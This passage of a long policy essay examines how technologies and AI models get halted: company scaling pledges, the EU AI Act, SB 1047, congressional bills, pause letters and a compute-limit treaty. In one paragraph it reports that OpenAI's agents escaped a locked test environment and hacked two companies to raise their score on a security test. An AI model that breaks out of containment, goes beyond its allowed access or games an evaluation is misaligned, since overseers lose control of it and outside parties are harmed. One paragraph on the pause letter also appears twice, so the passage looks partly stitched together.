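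In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, which can give an answer in two months. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have brought forward the COVID-19 vaccines by two months, or by six if researchers had ignored medical ethics and skipped the preparation. It spreads the pandemic's cost to the United States evenly over 25 months, so two months account for $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 deaths. A second method, comparing monthly deaths before and after vaccination, gives only 20,000 deaths. A separate study, described in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, estimates a gain of one to eight months and 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life.

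All these figures hold only if companies could have made the doses sooner. AI Impacts says that manufacturing might have taken too long for its six-month scenario to work. The trials were delayed rather than stopped, since researchers ran one for COVID-19 after the first vaccines were approved. Ethics boards have approved dozens of such trials for other diseases.

### What AI Impacts concluded

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains the three cases mainly through social norms. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk far more than a fine, because doctors and regulators might refuse to deal with it again. Scientists have particular influence early on, when politicians have few other people to ask. Memorable disasters such as Fukushima shape opinion for decades, though not always sensibly.

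The group also points to blame, since reviewers face public anger when they approve something harmful but rarely hear about it when they block something useful. What happened to the ethics board that approved GAO's fake surgical gel fits this explanation. But blame can't be the whole explanation, or wildlife officials would have stopped some projects too.

AI Impacts expects norms to matter for AI too, but it sees several differences. Many people have already built careers in AI, whereas geoengineering was barely a field when the taboo applied. Outsiders can recognize a reactor under construction, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. A single powerful system might also cause a global disaster even if most other projects stopped. Maas adds that past restraint often involved technologies that took long, uncertain work to develop and yielded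 nothing to sell along the way, which is much less true of AI. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), AI has both military and economic value, so companies would keep competing even if armies agreed to stop.

### Whether the technologies were worth building

Sceptics object that many of these technologies were not worth having. A ten-gigaton bomb has no sensible military use. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out after the 1900s partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries are a more obvious reason. If most of the catalogue is like this, it shows only that people tend not to build useless things, not whether they could resist building useful ones.

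Even the ban on chemical weapons, a standard example of moral restraint, may have depended on the weapons' low military value. The historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020) that the strongest armies gave up gas because it didn't work well for them. These armies survive by moving and hiding, and gas adds little to what their other weapons can do. On this view, the treaty mostly formalized a decision that generals had already made for practical reasons.

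The value of geoengineering is also disputed. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far had only marginal effects on human societies. If so, governments have had little reason to take the risk, and the trillions in AI Impacts' estimate are a future benefit that may never arrive.

Maas replies that people too readily assume an abandoned technology was never viable. In at least a few cases, the records suggest that governments held back because of risks, treaties or public pressure. AI Impacts gives a reply that seems stronger, which is that a technology may look poor because people restrained it. For example, showing that geoengineering is safe requires experiments, but opponents cite the lack of evidence when they block them. Reactors were getting cheaper until about 1970, when regulation and protest reduced the number that companies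 built, and the industry lost the chance to learn from building more. South Korea kept building, and its construction costs are about a quarter of the American level, so reactors don't have to be so expensive.

One way to test the objection is to compare countries that stopped a program with countries that continued. Concorde never justified its cost, France closed its large breeder reactor after little more than a decade, and the Soviet Union gained no obvious advantage from its germ weapons, so the countries that stopped those programs seem to have given up very little. But the United States gave up something real when it stopped building its collider, because the one in Geneva found the Higgs boson. Germany also did when it stopped using nuclear power, which still supplies most of France's electricity.

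The objection is probably right about most of the exotic weapons in Maas's list and wrong about nuclear power. It also fits the sixteen stops, where the people deciding seldom lost much. Even in the AI Impacts cases, where society lost an enormous amount, the decision-makers bore little of the loss. Merkel's government did not pay Germany's electricity bills, and an ethics board earns nothing from a faster vaccine. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt its own cases is uncertainty over who could have captured the value.

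### Why the catalogues give no halt rate

AI Impacts found cases for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by brainstorming, asking people and reading related work, and kept those where restraint seemed to have happened. Its list in *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also includes about a dozen cases it has not investigated, from airships to genetically modified crops. Like a list of famous cancellations, this list leaves out the technologies that went ahead, so it can't be used to calculate how often technologies are stopped.

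Maas's 160 candidates have the same gap. If all of them are genuine, the share of technologies that ended in restraint is 16% if people seriously considered 1,000 of this kind, and 0.8% if they considered 20,000. To measure the rate, someone would have to start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every weapon proposed to a defence ministry in a given year, and then follow each one.

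Nuclear weapons come closest to having such a list. Maas counts between 31 and 38 national programs that governments undertook or considered. Ten countries are known or widely believed to have built a bomb, so about 68% to 74% of the programs ended without one. That rate is high for such a powerful weapon, but it includes governments that only considered a program. Some of the governments that gave up also had little to lose. Sweden, for example, decided in the 1960s that a small arsenal would cost too much and might draw it into a war.

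## Powers to halt a particular AI model or training run

A company training an AI model can stop at any time without asking anyone. But it would lose the computing time it has paid for, the income it expected from the model, and perhaps its lead over rivals. In most of the stops that lasted, the people who made the decision gave up far less. An official who halted the same model would lose little, but no American law written for AI models yet gives a federal official the power to halt one.

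### What companies promised

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model would need at each level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main commitment was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

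Anthropic set this tripwire for itself, chose the thresholds, ran the tests and judged whether the safeguards were good enough. The closest mechanism in the record is the Nunn-McCurdy Act, under which a defense secretary decides whether the department's own weapons programs continue. Only about 8% of critical breaches under the act have led to a cancellation. Anthropic is not known to have paused a training run under its pledge. It could also rewrite its own policy, whereas only Congress can rewrite the Nunn-McCurdy limits.

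Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and improve the rest. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. TIME reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

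Anthropic's reasoning is again the prisoner's dilemma, in which a careful developer that stops alone falls behind while less careful ones continue. Critics think Anthropic dropped its promise when keeping it might have hurt the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. The two views are compatible, because if Anthropic is right that no company can stop alone without falling behind, outsiders should not rely on any company's promise to do so.

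Other developers have written similar policies. Meta promised in its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) to stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe if no safeguard would reduce the risk enough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an internal review before the company releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before release and, for the most dangerous models, during development. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. In each case the company itself decides whether a model is dangerous enough for the restrictions to apply.

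### Models that companies held back

Companies have limited or delayed releases more often than they have stopped training. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

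In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of its skill at hacking. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

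The restriction on Mythos lasted about two months and paused only its general release, while Anthropic went on developing models. It may have had more effect on governments. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in American policy after the announcement, most visibly among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident had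 prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay may have mattered more to Anthropic's competitive position than to safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that such a delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the figure from the model behind this estimate is slightly too low.

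Outsiders also have difficulty telling why a company held something back. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, sorted the reasons organizations abandon AI systems into six groups, including ethical concerns, legal worries, shortages of money or skill, and changes in company priorities. In real cases from an AI incident database and a survey of practitioners, they found that the reasons often had nothing to do with ethics. Calculating a halt rate for company safety policies would require separating models withheld as too dangerous from those that were too expensive or did not work well enough.

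### Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers general-purpose models and presumes that one poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

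Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission could order a company to stop selling a model in Europe but probably could not stop the training run that produced it, because the Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market. A model stays on sale unless the Commission intervenes, which it must justify and has no deadline to decide. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

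California nearly adopted such a power in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Before starting to train one, developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The attorney general could have sued a developer and asked a judge to order it to stop. The state would have had to prove its case, and the usual right of appeal would have applied. Training or use of the model could have continued in the meantime unless the judge issued a temporary order to halt it.

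Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in risky settings. Supporters thought the biggest models were the most likely to have new and dangerous abilities, and that a company spending $100 million to train a model could afford to test it.

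Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that state bills after SB 1047 focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over that bill. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not create a procedure for blocking a model.

### The bills in Congress

The American government currently reviews new models without a statute that authorizes the reviews. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models, the most capable ones, for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House has since set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by the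 director of national intelligence.

Three bills would give officials legal power to block AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and have advanced models evaluated. None would override stronger state laws.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which representatives from both parties introduced on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*.

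*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out the procedure in the July version. The secretary first orders a suspension on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the suspension lasts until the risk has passed. The developer can then ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary must justify the order. After that, the developer can go to the federal district court in Washington and then to the appeals court above it. A company that disobeys faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations are crimes.

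Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill. The new version still has no binding federal safety standards, and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

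The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight, which might amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

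Jacobs describes the emergency power as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The secretary would get it almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, long enough for a company that releases a new model every three months to release six.

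A narrower bill, announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws.

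None of these proposals is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The Congress that meets in January will have Democratic majorities, which may help the stricter bills, but the president can still veto them.

### Anthropic's three positions

Anthropic has supported a government power to block models throughout 2026, but it has described that power in three different ways. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, calls for a government power to "block or deter" the release of any model with a significant chance of causing a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, and contrasts it with a proposal OpenAI had published eight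 days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block anything.

The second version was a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. As Hashim (2026) describes the bill in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department could not issue an order itself but would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case against the model. It would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would cause the developer, its users and the public. The model could stay in use until the court ruled.

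Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from not suspending the model. The draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

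Amodei set out the third version on November 30, after calling on AI companies in September to improve their models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. Under this plan, the government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. Decisions would follow a defined administrative process, to avoid what Amodei calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

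Under the speed limit, a company that finished a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially, but if nobody acted during it, the company could go ahead. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own models.

If three generations of models each had to wait 75 days, and all research stopped during each wait, the total delay would be 225 days. In practice the delay would be shorter, because researchers would keep working with older models. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are the middle values of very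 wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

### How often officials would use these powers

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Who has to prove what | If nobody acts | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breach of the Act, or a serious systemic risk | European Commission | Commission: a measure is justified | Model stays on sale | Order to shut a licensed reactor |
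| SB 1047, vetoed | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court, if the attorney general sues | State: the developer broke the law | Model continues | Court order against the Tellico Dam |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Secretary: the order is justified | Model continues | Order to shut a licensed reactor |
| MONITOR Act | Plan to release an advanced model | Commerce Department regulator | Developer: the model deserves a licence | Model waits | Reactor licence |
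| SAFE AI Act, draft | Unacceptable test result, or immediate danger | Commerce secretary | Developer: the model meets federal standards | Release goes ahead after testing | Clinical hold |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reports | Federal court | Commerce Department: the risk exists | Model continues | Endangered species review |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | An agency | Agency: a reason to extend the wait | Company can use the model after 60 to 90 days | The FDA's 30-day window |

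The MONITOR Act, which looks like the strictest of these proposals, would make a model wait for approval, as reactor licensing does for reactors. By 2012 licensing boards had refused only two reactor applications, while companies had completed 133 reactors. Licensing AI models would probably lead to few refusals and some very long reviews. A long review would hurt an AI company much more than a utility, because a reactor that opens two years late can still run for decades, while a model that arrives a year late may be obsolete. Delaying a model is therefore closer to stopping it. But if the power covers only releases, a developer could still use the model inside the company during the review, including to build the next one, whereas a reactor produces nothing while it waits.

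Emergency orders to halt a model most resemble the reactor shutdowns of 1979, when the NRC closed five of the 25 plants whose designers had used a faulty method. That 20% shutdown rate applies only to plants with a known defect. Suppose companies release 40 frontier models a year and evaluators find a serious flaw in 5% of them, or two models. If officials halted a fifth of those, they would issue 0.4 orders a year, or one every two and a half years, and would halt 1% of all the models released.

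Even 1% may be too high for a law that applies only when a catastrophe is imminent. The NRC had to show only that it lacked assurance the plants were safe, and it acted even though a strong enough earthquake was very unlikely in any given year. A commerce secretary who thought a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that year could hardly call the disaster imminent. The NRC's engineers could also recalculate the force on a pipe, but nobody has an equally reliable way to calculate how an AI model will behave.

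The European power has the same precedent, but the Commission can talk to the developer first and accept a promise to fix the problem, much as wildlife officials look for alternatives before objecting to a project. The power is therefore likely to lead to changes in models more often than to their removal. It also applies only within the EU, so a model removed there could still run elsewhere, unlike a reactor that the NRC shuts down.

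Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, as endangered species law does. Under that law, wildlife officials stopped none of 88,290 projects in seven years. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of those projects were routine, while the Commerce Department would go to court only over a model that had already alarmed it. Even so, the share of all models halted would probably be close to zero.

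The waiting period and the SAFE AI Act's tests resemble the FDA's review of drug trials, in which a trial can start after 30 days unless officials object. The FDA put 8.9% of first applications on hold in 2013, and at most 4.4% were still on hold a year later. If an AI agency reviewed 20 models a year and put them on hold at the same rates, it would hold about two, and at most about one would still be on hold a year later.

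The FDA is the most hopeful precedent for anyone who wants these powers used, but it depends on conditions an AI agency would lack at first. FDA reviewers object routinely and have decades of experience with the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that most of what OpenAI's proposed system needs, including definitions of the thresholds and institutions to do the assessments, does not exist yet. The same is largely true of the bills. An inexperienced reviewer with a few dozen famous cases might be afraid to object to any of them, or might find that no developer could prove its model safe.

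Putting the Commerce Department in charge could also make halts less common, since promoting American business is one of its main jobs. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest before Congress split it up.

### Who should hold the power

Amodei's position is part of the argument for giving government the power to halt a model or training run. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. The record on self-restraint supports that doubt, since Anthropic justified dropping its pledge to pause by pointing to competitors that were racing ahead. A law that applied to all American developers would weaken that excuse.

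Lifland expects "many huge problems" and concedes that officials will have to make contested judgement calls because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. Lifland still supports the power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

The best counterargument is that officials might misuse the power. An official who can stop a company's main product at short notice can also threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. Requiring a judge's approval would be a sensible protection against a vindictive president, even if it is a poor way to respond to an emergency.

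The procedure in the July version of the FRONTIER Act is a reasonable compromise between these fears. The secretary can act immediately but has to defend the order soon afterwards, first at a hearing and then in court. A mistaken refusal to act could do much more harm than a mistaken order, which would lose a developer some weeks of business. This is particularly true if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because no order can recall copies already downloaded. Somebody who thinks catastrophe very unlikely and political abuse fairly likely could still prefer to leave the decision to a court.

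Opponents also suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that large companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Amodei's proposals would be easier for Anthropic to follow than for a start-up, but they cover only frontier models, which few start-ups can afford to train. He also opposes weakening developers' liability for harm and thinks states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, positions that a company looking for protection would have little reason to take. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both points but considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

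Others object that stopping one model at a time is not enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland also wants an international agreement. Amodei, however, rejects a general halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

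### Waymo's cars on California freeways

California has already halted one use of an AI system. On November 11, 2026, the state barred Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, from running driverless taxis on its freeways. Several of the cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, nobody crashed or was hurt. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

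The order did not affect most of Waymo's business. A week later its cars were still operating on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The closest precedent is the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, which the NRC shut before any accident because of its operators' behaviour. There, as with California's decision on Waymo, a regulator had already given the company permission to operate and could restrict it quickly. California's decision was easier because Waymo could carry on elsewhere and highway patrol officers had been present when the cars made driving errors, whereas a dangerous ability in a language model may be invisible until somebody uses it.

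The bar may also have made some passengers' rides more dangerous, if Waymo's safety record holds on freeways. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But an average over so many miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle a closed road, and the state did not ban them from the streets where most of their record comes from.

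California went further in October 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Officials also said Cruise had withheld information about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. As with the German breeder reactor at Kalkar, a regulator made the program much more expensive to continue, and the funder ended it.

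### The lawsuit of November 2026

Some campaigners are asking a court to order a halt under existing law. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

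California judges can order a business to stop an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, so the plaintiffs do not need a new statute. But they have the burden of proof, and a private plaintiff must also show that it lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the claim is about a disaster that has not happened. Development continues during the case unless the judge grants a temporary order. To get one, the plaintiffs would need to persuade the judge that they were likely to win and that letting development continue until trial would do more harm than pausing it.

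The executives' warnings are probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because a company that has publicly warned that its technology might be catastrophic cannot easily tell a court that the danger is imaginary. The companies can answer that they issued the warnings while arguing for careful development, and that a halt in San Francisco would leave foreign developers free to continue.

The Supreme Court's order against the Tellico Dam is the most encouraging precedent for the plaintiffs. But the justices applied a statute that plainly barred federal agencies from destroying an endangered species' habitat. No statute bars AI companies from building a more capable model, so a California judge would have to read that ban into the word "unfair". Congress also overrode the Tellico order the next year.

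## General pauses on AI development and limits on computing power

A government that halts one AI model leaves every other developer free to continue. Some researchers, campaigners and politicians therefore want to halt a whole class of work, by banning the largest training runs or restricting the data centres they need. No government has adopted a general pause on AI development. Hundreds of American towns and counties have stopped approving data centres, mostly over power bills, water and noise, but this has delayed few projects.

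### The calls for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs refused, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the use of products already on sale could continue, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 30,000 people signed the letter (Aguirre, *The Pause Letter*, 2024).

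In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on AI labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, publicly launched a rival AI company, xAI, that July. The limit would also have been difficult to apply. The institute described the models it wanted paused both as "larger" than GPT-4 and as more powerful, but a smaller model can be more powerful if its developer trains it better. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size secret, so its rivals could not have known whether their own models were larger.

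The Future of Life Institute's next attempt, in October 2025, had no end date. Its signers want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would substantially outperform people at all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the institute's next newsletter, including eight Nobel laureates. Like the biologists who oppose mirror bacteria, the signers put the burden of proof on the builders, but they did not name anyone to decide when scientists agree.

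In July 2026 employees of the AI companies asked for something milder. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). A week later, more than 1,200 employees published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026)).

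*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signers. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324 signers. OpenAI also endorsed the effort as a company. The signers did not ask anyone to stop yet. Mowshowitz defends that choice in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that unprepared governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

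On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called the bill's support in Congress unclear, and it has not become law.

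The bill defines superintelligence very broadly. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, according to the sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Reason magazine objects that this covers products people already use (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). That seems a fair reading, and it would mean that a ban meant to prevent a future danger would also require current models to be withdrawn. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

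### A treaty to limit training

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The newer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), limits training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither.

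The limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that every country could join. They would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out, and could punish a country that tried to build superintelligence, starting with sanctions and going as far as disrupting the project. The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years, there is a consensus on methods, and a single monitored project can proceed cautiously. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist and propose starting with transparency measures.

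*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that even if superintelligence would be catastrophic, the case for the treaty also depends on showing that a treaty is the best way to avoid the catastrophe and that countries must enact it now. MIRI's researchers have argued for these two claims less fully than for the danger itself. Their main argument for acting now is that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control its use as well as its training.

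### Counting chips

An inspector can't see operations, but can count chips and measure how long they run:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when it runs at half its rated speed. That gives these rough figures:

| Operations | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Time on 16 H100s |
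|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 | 2 weeks |
| 10²⁴ | 260 | 4 years |
| 10²⁶ | 26,000 | 400 years |

The largest training runs are hard to hide. A cluster of 26,000 chips would cost about $800 million at the prices in the MIRI draft and draw roughly 36 megawatts, as much as a small town. But a cluster of 260 chips would cost about $8 million and fit in an ordinary office building. A stricter cap is therefore harder to enforce, because smaller clusters can violate it.

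The draft bans groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. A violator who wanted to finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days would need about 16 secret sites and a way to link them.

Inspectors would begin with chipmakers' sales records and reports from owners. They would use electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to look for missing chips. Inside monitored data centres, they would check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. At first this would require constant physical access. Engineers might later build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips, which would allow fewer visits.

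Advocates' best argument is that few companies can make these chips. Most of the advanced ones come from factories in Taiwan that depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A government can monitor that supply chain more easily than it can monitor laboratories growing germs. China is building its own chip industry, though, so the advantage may shrink.

Monitoring only new chips also misses those already sold. If the world has the equivalent of 10 million H100s and inspectors find 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could still complete almost four runs of 10²⁶ operations every 90 days. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on locating existing chips, and expect that voluntary reporting would leave China and the United States each convinced that the other was hiding some.

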